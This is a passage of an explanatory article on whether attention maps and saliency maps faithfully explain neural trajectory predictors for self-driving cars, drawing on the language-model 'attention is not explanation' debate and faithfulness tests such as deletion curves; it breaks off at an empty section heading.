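# Do attention maps and saliency maps explain deep trajectory predictors?

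## What trajectory predictors take in and what attention and saliency maps show

A trajectory predictor is a neural network that takes the recent past of a traffic scene and outputs one or more future paths for a road user. In a self-driving car, it runs after perception, which detects and tracks surrounding objects, and before planning, which chooses the car's next move. *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2025) defines the general task as estimating an agent's states over a future window from its states over a past window and any relevant context. An agent is any moving road user in the scene. The target agent is the one whose future the network predicts, and the ego vehicle is the self-driving car itself.

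Nobody can tell why a predicted path bends left by inspecting these networks' many learned parameters, so researchers draw maps of the scene instead. An attention map colours the scene by numbers the network computes while making a prediction, and a saliency map colours it by importance scores that a separate procedure computes afterwards. Both often look convincing, with the car in front or the pedestrian at the kerb highlighted. Researchers disagree about whether these maps show what the network used or only approximate it.

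### Inside a typical predictor

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with all the usual parts that predicts the path of one vehicle. Its input covers a 50-metre square of road, extending 40 metres ahead of the vehicle, 10 behind and 25 to either side. For every agent in the square, the network receives a short history that gives two coordinates, speed, acceleration and rate of change of heading at each time step. It also receives a map as an overhead image showing lanes and their directions, the drivable area, sidewalks and crosswalks. Some other driving networks start from raw camera images instead.

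A history encoder, here an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time), compresses each agent's history into a vector. An image network processes the map and outputs a 28 by 28 grid of feature vectors, with each cell covering a square of road about 1.8 metres on a side. The model then places each neighbour's history vector in the cell where that neighbour is, alongside the map features. An interaction encoder uses attention to reduce the whole grid to one summary vector. A decoder, another LSTM, turns the summary into a path, with a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for every future position.

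Messaoud and colleagues run the interaction step 16 times in parallel, each time with different learned parameters, to get 16 paths. A further layer gives each path a probability. They predict several paths because a driver nearing a junction may turn or carry on. Each recording contains only one outcome, so the main training error corrects only the path that best fits it, leaving the others free to cover other manoeuvres.

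The usual score for such output is minADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest of the predicted ones:

$$\text{minADE}_k = \min_{l \le k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_l^{\,t} - y^{t}\rVert$$

Here $y^t$ is the true position at future step $t$, $\hat{y}_l^{\,t}$ is the position on the $l$-th most probable predicted path, and $T$ is the number of steps. A test set's score is the mean over its cases. Messaoud and colleagues predicted six seconds ahead on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Their model's average error was 3.69 metres for its most probable path and 1.03 metres for the best of 15 paths. Holding the vehicle's speed and heading constant gave an error of 4.61 metres. The metric is generous because extra paths can lower the error but never raise it. The error fell from 3.48 to 1.02 metres when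 the model went from one parallel attention step to 16, and some of that gain surely comes from having 16 paths to choose from.

minADE is also an open-loop measure. In open loop, researchers compare the network's output with recorded traffic, and nothing the network outputs can alter the recording. In closed loop the network drives a simulated car, so a bad output puts the car somewhere it should not be and the next input reflects that. According to *AutoE2E* (2026), research on end-to-end driving, in which one network goes from sensor images to a driving plan, grew up largely around open-loop evaluation on nuScenes. The difference matters for explanations too. A neighbour whose removal barely shifts minADE on a recording might still decide, in closed loop, whether the car brakes in time.

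### Attention weights and the maps people draw from them

Attention is a way of averaging many vectors into one, with weights that the network computes afresh for each scene. The target's history vector yields a query $q$. Every grid cell $i$ yields a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

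$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad A = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The left-hand formula is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to one. The number $d$ is the length of the key vectors (64 in this model), and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The result $A$ is the summary that the decoder receives.

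An attention map is a plot of the $\alpha_i$, so it leaves out the values $v_i$ and everything the decoder does later. Messaoud and colleagues also attach the target's own history vector to $A$ before decoding, so the target's past motion reaches the decoder by a second route that has no attention weights to plot. The attention map could show strong contrasts between cells even if the decoder relied almost entirely on that second route. Because each cell holds both map and agent features, a high weight on a cell with a pedestrian at a crosswalk cannot be attributed to the pedestrian rather than the crosswalk.

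Each of the 16 paths has its own attention map, and Messaoud and colleagues published several. For paths that go straight, the high weights fall on the drivable area ahead and on the leading vehicles. They fall nearer to the target when the predicted speed is low and farther away when it is high. For one left turn, they fall on vehicles in the opposite lane that are turning right. For another left turn and a right turn, they fall on pedestrians standing on both sides of a crosswalk. These are roughly the places a learner driver should look. Averaged over the whole test set, the weights are also high on leading vehicles, surrounding agents and the part of the map in the direction of the manoeuvre.

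Messaoud and colleagues are cautious in places, writing that the attention maps "seem to" assign high weights to agents that could interact with the target, but they conclude that visualising the maps "reveals the importance" of the agents and map features for each manoeuvre. Their experiments don't quite support that conclusion. They trained one version of the model without the road map and another without the neighbours, and the full model did best. This is decent evidence that both inputs help overall, but not that two particular pedestrians influenced one particular right turn. Testing that would require deleting the pedestrians and running the network again, which they did not do. Messaoud and colleagues also report that the model failed to take the direction of traffic into account in that turn, so the predicted path was wrong even though the highlights looked sensible.

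Newer predictors are also interpreted through their attention weights. *GContextFormer* (2025) predicts vehicle paths at highway ramps and projects its attention weights back onto the road, so that each pattern can be read as showing "which neighbor" drove the prediction. In an example with five neighbors, one attention component ranks a car in the lane to the left second, while another gives that car almost no weight. The paper interprets this as appropriate filtering of a car that matters to the scene but not to the target's path. That may be right, but a reader who saw only one of the two maps would reach a different conclusion about which neighbor drove the prediction than a reader who saw only the other. *VISTA* (2025), a pedestrian predictor, makes a stronger claim, presenting the display of attention matrices beside the predicted paths as what makes the model interpretable.

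Researchers commonly use attention to explain planning and prediction networks. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) systematically reviews 84 papers. One of its categories covers explanations that arise as a by-product of running the network, and the overwhelming majority of the planning and prediction methods in that category rely on attention. Researchers typically inspect the attention scores and sometimes plot them as heat maps or bar graphs. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no user studies in that category.

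### Saliency maps

Attention maps exist only for networks that use attention. Saliency methods apply more widely because they need not be built into the network and can be used after training. Gradient-based methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Relevance-propagation methods start with the output and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a score. Perturbation-based methods blank out, blur or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, are usually estimated this way.

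*TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, to the path that a driving network plans for the ego vehicle. The maps cover seven camera views in two left turns, one by day and one at night. With one version of the network, the maps highlight the area around a vulnerable road user (such as a pedestrian or cyclist) at the front left. This is less apparent with the other version. *TuringPAI* treats this as a qualitative difference that may point to an additional visual cue, and a comparison by eye can support little more than that. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps to check whether a steering network responds to the relevant parts of the road after retraining for left-hand traffic.

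### What one can ask of a map

People may mean any of three things when they call a map a good explanation, and confusing these meanings leads to poor arguments.

Plausibility is whether a map looks right to a person. A map that highlights pedestrians at a crosswalk is plausible. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what the network used. If the network turned the predicted path right because of the target's speed and the curve of the lane, a map that highlights the pedestrians is plausible but unfaithful. Even a faithful map doesn't show how the network combined its inputs, because it gives only one number per place. If the pedestrians did affect the prediction, they might have slowed the predicted path or moved it sideways, or they might have mattered only because there was no car ahead, and the map doesn't show which.

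Plausibility is easy to judge, but it can easily be mistaken for the other properties of an explanation. *TPK* (2025), a predictor with built-in prior knowledge, measures interpretability as the gap between the network's attention scores and the importance scores that a separate model of road-user interaction assigns to the same agents. A small gap means that the attention agrees with a prior idea of which agents matter, so the gap measures plausibility. It correlated only weakly with prediction error, measured as minADE. For networks without the built-in prior, the correlation was 0.03 or 0.13, depending on which model supplied the importance scores. With the prior built in, the best configuration reached 0.23 and another had a correlation of −0.13.

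Establishing that an attention or saliency map is faithful requires an experiment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a two-part definition of faithfulness that also works well for driving. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when one intervenes on the inputs, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The second condition matters because if a researcher paints a black square over a pedestrian, the network may react to the square, which is unlike anything in its training data, and that reaction need not reflect how the network normally works.

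*GContextFormer* and *VISTA* treat attention maps as explanations. This view has some merit, because attention weights are part of the model's computation, whereas saliency scores are reconstructed afterwards. The opposing view is that an attention map at best approximates feature importance, which is how much the model's output or error changes when an input is removed in a specified way. Kuznietsov and colleagues are closer to this second view. They warn that attention weights can give a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, and that importance is not causality, since one can often alter the supposedly important features without affecting the prediction. Language model researchers have had the same debate since 2019, as *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) recounts.

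Experiments can help decide between the two views. If the map explains the prediction, then in nearly every scene, deleting a neighbour with a high weight should change the predicted path more than deleting one with a low weight. If the map only approximates an explanation, this should hold on average but fail often. Attention may also do well on such tests in one network and badly in another. *CVTA* (2026) tests a predictor for irregular time series, unrelated to driving. It compares the change in error when the weights of the three most attended variables are set to zero with the change when those of the three least attended are, and concludes that the predictor's weights are faithful. The attention formula neither guarantees nor rules out the same result for a traffic scene.

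### Who depends on the answer

When a predicted path cuts a corner too close to a cyclist, a developer will want to know whether the network ignored the cyclist or used the cyclist and still got the path wrong. These faults need different repairs, and an unfaithful map can lead the developer to the wrong one. Some testing tools use heat maps without a person interpreting them. *XMutant* (2025) describes a failure predictor for lane-keeping systems that converts heat maps into confidence scores, on the theory that an unusual heat map indicates unexpected conditions.

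Accident investigators have less room for error because they often can't rerun the event. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a young girl, Molly, as she crosses a road alone. With no eyewitnesses, investigators must rely on what the car recorded. Suppose the record includes an attention map with a bright patch over Molly. If the map is faithful, the predictor used information about her, and the fault probably lies further on, in the decoder or the planner. An investigator who relies on a map that is merely plausible could clear the component that failed.

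Safety standards may require more than faithfulness. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) used four publications on road-vehicle and machine-learning safety to derive 19 criteria for the evidence a safety case needs. The criteria for incident investigation include locating the fault and distinguishing a root cause from a symptom. They then rated six kinds of explanation solely on the form of their output. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based heat map, satisfied two of the 19 criteria, partly satisfied three and failed 14, because it produces a set of scores that don't link causes to effects. Attention maps were not among the six, but their output has the same limitation.

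The verdict depends on reading "causal" in the standards strictly, as requiring knowledge of what would happen under an intervention. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria less tied to particular methods. An output in the right form can also have the wrong content. Under their scoring rule, a causal diagram with its arrows in the wrong places would still meet the criterion for a directed chain.

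## Why an attention weight can differ from an input's contribution

Attention weights are only one part of the calculation behind a prediction, so a plot of them doesn't directly show how the prediction came about. An input can add almost nothing to the output despite a large weight, or a lot despite a small one. Researchers worked most of this out on language models, and only some of the evidence transfers to traffic.

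### A large weight on a small vector

In the attention formula, input $i$ adds the vector $\alpha_i v_i$ to the output. The length of that vector is $\alpha_i \lVert v_i \rVert$, the weight times the length (or norm) of the value vector, and an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a predictor computes these numbers for three agents near the target:

| Agent | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of what it adds |
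|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Oncoming car | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The van has twice the attention weight of the cyclist, but the cyclist adds ten times as much to the output as the van does. Even the oncoming car adds more than the van.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that separates two passages of text, and that changing those weights doesn't affect its predictions of the missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured both the weights and the vector lengths on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. The marker's vectors were short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so the marker added little.

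One interpretation is that the marker lets an attention layer do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the layer has to assign weight even when no input is useful. Likewise, if a parked van is the only other agent on the road, a predictor that attends only to neighbouring agents gives the van a weight of exactly 1, whether or not the van matters.

The problem was much milder for ordinary words. Their weights and lengths were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and the lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their average, so the weights were a fair guide to how much these words added. The twentyfold gap between van and cyclist is extreme by comparison, although lengths in BERT's most variable attention unit ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Measurement is needed to tell whether a given trajectory predictor resembles the mild case or the extreme one. Researchers at Motional, a self-driving company,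 have used the vector norm on traffic scenes.

Multiplying an attention weight by the length of the vector it scales accounts for the vector's size but ignores its direction. Two agents that each add a vector of length 0.6 cancel out if the vectors point in opposite directions. The decoder may also respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

### Information that goes around attention

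Most modern attention layers add their input back to their output through a residual connection. Each vector leaving the layer is therefore the sum of what attention gathered from elsewhere and what was already there. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of each outgoing vector in BERT comes from other words. The share is 97.1% based on the attention weights alone. It falls to 85.2% when the calculation includes the lengths of the value vectors, to 22.3% when it also includes the residual connection, and to 18.8% when it adds the rescaling step that follows.

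The 18.8% figure is for BERT and shouldn't be applied to trajectory predictors. Kobayashi and colleagues note that most words in BERT's input are unmasked and already fit their context, so the model probably just reproduces them, which favours leaving their vectors unchanged. Shallower versions of BERT also mixed more, with 37% coming from other words in the smallest one. But a trajectory predictor may also rely on the bypass, because a vehicle's recent motion is a good guide to where it will be in a few seconds. Messaoud and colleagues' network has such a bypass for the target vehicle's history, and a baseline that held speed and heading constant had an average error within a metre of the network's for its most probable path.

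The time-series model *CVTA* includes the bypass in its final equation, which adds two attention-based corrections to the last observed value. In one intensive-care case, the patient's last lactate reading was 16.96 and the corrections were 4.13 and 0.24, so the model predicted 21.33. A chart of the attention weights shows only how the model computed the corrections, which make up about a fifth of the prediction. Because the weights always sum to one, the chart would look the same if the corrections were a hundred times smaller.

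### Inputs that are already mixed

In a model with several attention layers, the vectors entering the second layer no longer describe single agents. Suppose the first layer makes the vector at a pedestrian's position half pedestrian and half approaching car, and leaves the car's own vector unchanged. In the second layer, the target puts a weight of 0.8 on the pedestrian's position and 0.2 on the car's. If all the value vectors have the same length, the car's total share is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the pedestrian's is 0.4. A map of the second layer would show the pedestrian as four times as important as the car.

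*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used a gradient-based measure to show that information from different words mixes heavily inside language models. It also found that one could usually still identify which word a vector started from, though less reliably in later layers. So the label "pedestrian" on a deep vector is informative but leaves out the other inputs mixed into it.

How badly this affects a trajectory predictor depends on its design. Messaoud and colleagues encode each neighbour's history separately and apply attention once, so the attention layer receives the agents' histories unmixed. Their map features, however, first pass through an image network, and such networks normally blend each cell with its surroundings. A predictor that stacks several interaction layers has much the same problem as a language model.

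### Different weights, same output

Suppose there are $n$ inputs, each with a value vector of $d_v$ numbers. Changing every weight $\alpha_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ leaves the output as it was if

$$\sum_i \delta_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \delta_i = 0,$$

where the second condition keeps the sum of the weights at one. That makes $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. When $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, solutions other than zero always exist. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them valid. For instance, if three inputs have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The first set points to the middle input and the second points away from it.

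*On Identifiability in Transformers* proved that different attention weights can give the same output when the sequence is longer than the dimension of the attention unit. Messaoud and colleagues' grid has 784 cells. If the value vectors have 64 numbers, like the keys, there are at least 719 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the output. A predictor that attends to ten neighbours with vectors of the same size normally has none, unless some of those vectors are combinations of the others. The argument therefore counts against maps drawn over grids and long lists of lane segments much more than against arrows drawn between a few cars.

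The original proof that attention weights aren't unique is open to objection even for grids, because it leaves out the fact that a network has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out this omission and finds that whether softmax weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the keys. With the keys fixed and 64 numbers in the query, the scores for 784 cells can vary in at most 64 independent ways, so changing the query can't produce most of the alternative weightings.

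One method of correcting the weights removes the part that has no effect on the output, but what remains is no longer a set of proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that makes the weights unique and keeps them as proportions. However, uniqueness does not guarantee faithfulness. Even if the weights of the van, cyclist and oncoming car were the only ones that gave that output, the van's would still be misleading.

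### The dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the public argument with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with attention to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another, then ran two kinds of test.

The first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in output after leaving a word out. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients for each dataset and class lay between 0.08 and 0.47, and between attention and leaving a word out it lay between 0.05 and 0.44. The two other measures mostly agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

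In the other kind of test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but a very different set that highlighted "was" gave the same score of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006. One exception was hospital notes showing that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

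When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simpler one that processes each word on its own, the correlations between attention weights and gradients rose much higher, to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent encoder caused the weaker correlations because it lets every word influence the vector at every position. This mixing suggests that attention weights should match gradients more closely in predictors that encode each agent separately than they did in the recurrent text classifiers.

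Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the evidence from replacing the weights. They argued that a network learns its attention together with its other layers, so substituting weights it never computed reveals little about the weights it did compute. Searching for replacements separately for each text also allows far too much freedom, since a typical film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady. Even if the search finds a second explanation, the first may still be true.

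They proposed four tests of their own:

- Training the network with equal weights on every word shows whether attention is needed at all. On two news datasets it made almost no difference (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, using F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- Training eight copies from different random starting points shows how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less impressive.
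- Handing the weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation shows whether they carry useful information. On the diabetes notes this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.
- Training a whole second network to copy the first one's predictions with different attention gives a fairer adversary. Such networks do exist. One matched the original's accuracy on film reviews with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

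When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the simpler network the second network's weights, its score on the diabetes notes fell to 0.503, and it also did badly on both sentiment datasets. On anaemia records it did as well as with the original weights. They conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, and that whether this counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. That seems right, but the simpler network's scores can't establish faithfulness, because they only show that the weights are useful to another network, and the first network could still get most of its answer some other way.

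The test with equal weights is the easiest to apply to trajectory predictors. If a predictor trained with equal weights on every neighbour has nearly the same minADE as one with learned weights, there is little point in interpreting the learned attention map. Equal weights might well hurt a trajectory predictor more than they hurt the news classifiers, because relating a target to its neighbours is arguably closer to translation than to text classification. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite evidence that equal weights substantially degrade translation, while random weights barely harm text classification.

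Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention for this purpose. Most papers in the dispute are about which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader is a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for that goal and typically follow the whole computation from input to output, including the routes around attention, whereas an attention weight describes one step in it. They also take little compute, often one forward and one backward pass. Since researchers check attention against gradients, they could use the gradients instead.

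This argument applies to cars as much as to words, and it is hard to rebut if the goal is the one Bastings and Filippova describe. It doesn't establish that any particular saliency method is faithful, and gradient methods have their own faults. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attention might suit a different reader or purpose, and that a list of scores from any method can't fully explain a complicated prediction.

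### Highlighted inputs that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish an input that supports a prediction from one that opposes it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that a model rates as negative and that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". An attention map can highlight both phrases, even though "good service" counts against that rating.

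Their test takes the input $x^*$ to which an explanation gives the largest score (ignoring the sign), removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the explanation gave $x^*$ a positive score, removing $x^*$ should lower confidence, making $\Delta C$ positive. The explanation has failed on that example if confidence rises instead. Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results, to reduce the risk that confidence changes only because the altered input looks strange to the model.

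Plain attention failed on 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Picking inputs and signs at random would fail about half the time, so attention did better than chance, but it still failed too often to reassure an accident investigator. Multiplying the weights by their gradients cut the failure rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

Part of this gain came from the gradient's sign. Keeping only the sign cut failures on reviews from 31% to 16% without changing which input ranked top. Using only the gradient's size, which can't indicate opposition, gave 15% because it often picks a different input. Multiplying by vector length, the remedy for the parked van, didn't solve the problem because the result is always positive, as with plain attention. These two performed worst among the attention-based methods. Failures also became more common in networks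 with more layers.

### The recent case for attention

Much of the later work tries to improve attention maps rather than abandon them. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) work with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. They start from attention rollout, which addresses the mixing problem by multiplying the weights of successive layers together to trace them back to the original patches. They apply rollout separately to each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel), keep only the values well above that head's average, and combine what is left.

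The filtered attention maps are informative. Ayyar and colleagues tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing parts of each image, once starting with the regions the map ranked most important and once with those it ranked least important. They scored each map by the difference in effect between the two orders. Filtered attention scored 8.05, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 1.26 for a map that highlights the centre. The best saliency method scored 8.69 but took about seven times as long per image.

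Filtering alone lowered the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.345 to 0.323 on photographs of Mexican buildings and from 0.324 to 0.323 on a dataset of busier scenes. A variant that also uses gradients lowered the score on the buildings further, to 0.282. The filtered maps also matched human gaze somewhat better than rollout did, but that is evidence only of plausibility.

This filtering does not use the value vectors. For the three agents in the table, a threshold of one standard deviation above the average keeps the van and removes the cyclist. Rollout also assigns equal fixed shares to the residual connection and attention, although the residual connection's measured share in BERT was far larger.

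*CVTA* is closer to trajectory prediction because it outputs continuous quantities. Its faithfulness test used intensive-care records with 37 variables. Setting the three largest weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's normal error. Doing the same with the three smallest weights changed the error by only about 0.00001. The effect of removing the largest weights varied between quantities, with the error rising 47-fold for blood sodium but by less than half for ALT, a liver enzyme.

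The weights in this model clearly affect its output, and the design helps explain why. Each variable is encoded separately and passes through a single attention step, so the variables don't mix before attention, much as in the simpler network that did well in Jain and Wallace's tests. But comparing the largest weights with the smallest is an easy test to pass, because removing a weight close to zero can hardly change the output, whatever the value vector. Comparing the top three weights with the next three would be a better test of whether the ranking is right.

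Removing the van also rescales the other weights, from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The cyclist then adds a vector of length 1.5 instead of 0.6, so the output changes a great deal even though the van added only 0.06. A test like the one in *CVTA* would rank the van as important, and in one sense it would be correct, because the van's large weight was reducing the cyclist's contribution. The same thing happens if a researcher deletes the van from the scene and lets softmax redistribute the weights. An attention weight can therefore be a good guide to how much an input adds and a bad guide to how much the output changes when that input is removed, or the reverse.

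### When the output is a path

Jain and Wallace's finding that very different attention weights can leave a prediction unchanged probably applies only partly to trajectory predictors. They tested models with simple outputs, such as a class or an answer, and excluded tasks whose output is a sequence. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one number, which can easily stay the same when the weights change. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had more effect on answering questions about news stories, the most open-ended of the tasks. A trajectory predictor that outputs six seconds of future positions for several possible paths has many more values that a change in the weights could affect.

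Someone repeating the experiment on cars would also have to decide how close two predicted paths must be to count as the same. Jain and Wallace allowed a difference of 0.01 in probability for their classifiers. There is no obvious equivalent in metres, and a tolerance of 10 centimetres could easily lead to a different conclusion from a tolerance of one metre. The algebraic result doesn't need a tolerance, because if two sets of weights produce exactly the same attention output and nothing else changes, the decoder produces exactly the same paths.

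The violation test requires a single number that can go up or down, and a path is not a single number. The number could be the probability that the predictor assigns to a particular path, or how far along the road the target gets in three seconds, but the test's result may depend on which is used. For example, a pedestrian at a crosswalk might make the predictor assign more probability to a path that stops and less to one that drives on. Messaoud and colleagues' network produces a separate attention map for each path, and the pedestrian could have a high attention weight in both.

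## What saliency methods compute and how their faithfulness is measured

Saliency methods typically take the whole computation into account, but only approximately. One score per input would fully describe the network only if its output were a weighted sum of its inputs. A deep network's response to an input can level off, reverse or depend on what else is in the scene, so anyone designing a saliency method must choose which aspect of the response to report.

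### Gradients, baselines and saturation

Let $f(x)$ be one number that the network computes from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The simplest saliency score for input $i$ is the gradient:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to input $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes slightly. Suppose a car brakes with strength $f(x) = \min(1, x)$, where $x$ grows as a pedestrian gets closer and 1 is full braking. At $x = 2$ the brakes are already fully on, so a small change in $x$ makes no difference and the gradient is 0. A gradient map would give the pedestrian zero importance, although the car wouldn't brake at all if $x$ were 0. Researchers call this failure saturation.

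Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the actual input with a baseline input $x'$ and averaging the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

With a baseline of 0, the line in the braking example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which attributes all of the braking to the pedestrian. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

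The score depends on the baseline. From a baseline of 1, the whole line lies where braking is already at its maximum, so the score is 0 again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-input example in which the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both inputs equal 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 1/2. From (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1. If $x_1$ stands for a pedestrian and $x_2$ for a crosswalk, the pedestrian's share drops from half to zero only because the analyst chose a baseline that already contained the pedestrian. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines.

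Sarpong and Commey call a method additive if its scores are meant to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. They organise the field, from Shapley values to relevance propagation, by five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which reference input, or baseline, to use, which path to follow from there to the real input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how to share out a quantity layer by layer. A heat map published without these choices is hard to interpret. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) points out that the common all-black baseline makes integrated gradients insensitive to black objects, because a black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. This is a problem on the road, where black cars and dark clothing are common.

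Grad-CAM works on the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an image network, each a coarse grid of responses to some learned pattern. It averages the output's gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight, sums the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to fit the image. Setting negatives to zero hides evidence against the prediction. Averaging also loses information. If a pattern raises the output on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is 0 and it doesn't appear in the result. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, drops the averaging to improve faithfulness.

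### Which number to explain

Like the violation test, these formulas need a single output number. A predictor that outputs sixteen paths, each with twelve time steps and two coordinates per step, produces 384 coordinates plus a probability for each path. The first item on Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting saliency scores is to state which output the scores refer to. This is hard for a path predictor, though rarely for an image classifier.

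A saliency map for the sideways position of the most probable path after three seconds shows which inputs affect the predicted steering, and a map for the forward position shows which affect the predicted speed. A map for a path's probability shows which inputs affect the choice between manoeuvres. A pedestrian who makes a right turn less likely without changing its shape would be bright only in the probability map.

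Adding up the positions over all time steps can cancel effects, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If moving a parked van slightly would push the early part of the path left and the late part right by the same amount, the van's score is 0.

Explaining the prediction error raises other problems. The error depends on the true future, so nobody can compute it in a moving car. For the squared distance between the predicted position $\hat{y}$ and the true position $y$, the gradient is

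$$\frac{\partial \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2}{\partial x_i} = 2(\hat{y} - y)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i},$$

which is zero for every input when the prediction is exactly right. The map goes blank on the network's best predictions. Deleting inputs has a similar blind spot, because a deletion that moves the path from one metre left of the truth to one metre right of it leaves the error unchanged. With minADE, the closest path may also be a different one after the deletion, so the comparison is no longer between two versions of the same path.

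### Deletion and insertion curves

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly, usually with a deletion curve. They replace inputs with a baseline, starting with the highest-scored, and plot the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-scored parts first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. These curves can reveal when the highest-scored inputs have no effect on the network's output.

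Tests that alter the input can also mislead badly, because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with ResNet-50, an image classifier that labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because it hadn't been trained on such images.

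A steep deletion curve may therefore mean that the map highlights what the network used, or only that the deletions made the image too unusual for the network to handle. Blurring the deleted region or filling it in with a generative model makes the image less unusual, though a generative model introduces its own errors.

Deletion tests suit predictors that receive a list of agents better than they suit image networks, because a street with one fewer parked van is still an ordinary street. Some deletions still produce odd scenes. Removing the first car in a queue at a red light, for example, leaves the cars behind it stopped with empty road ahead, a situation that may be rare in the training data.

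### Necessity and sufficiency

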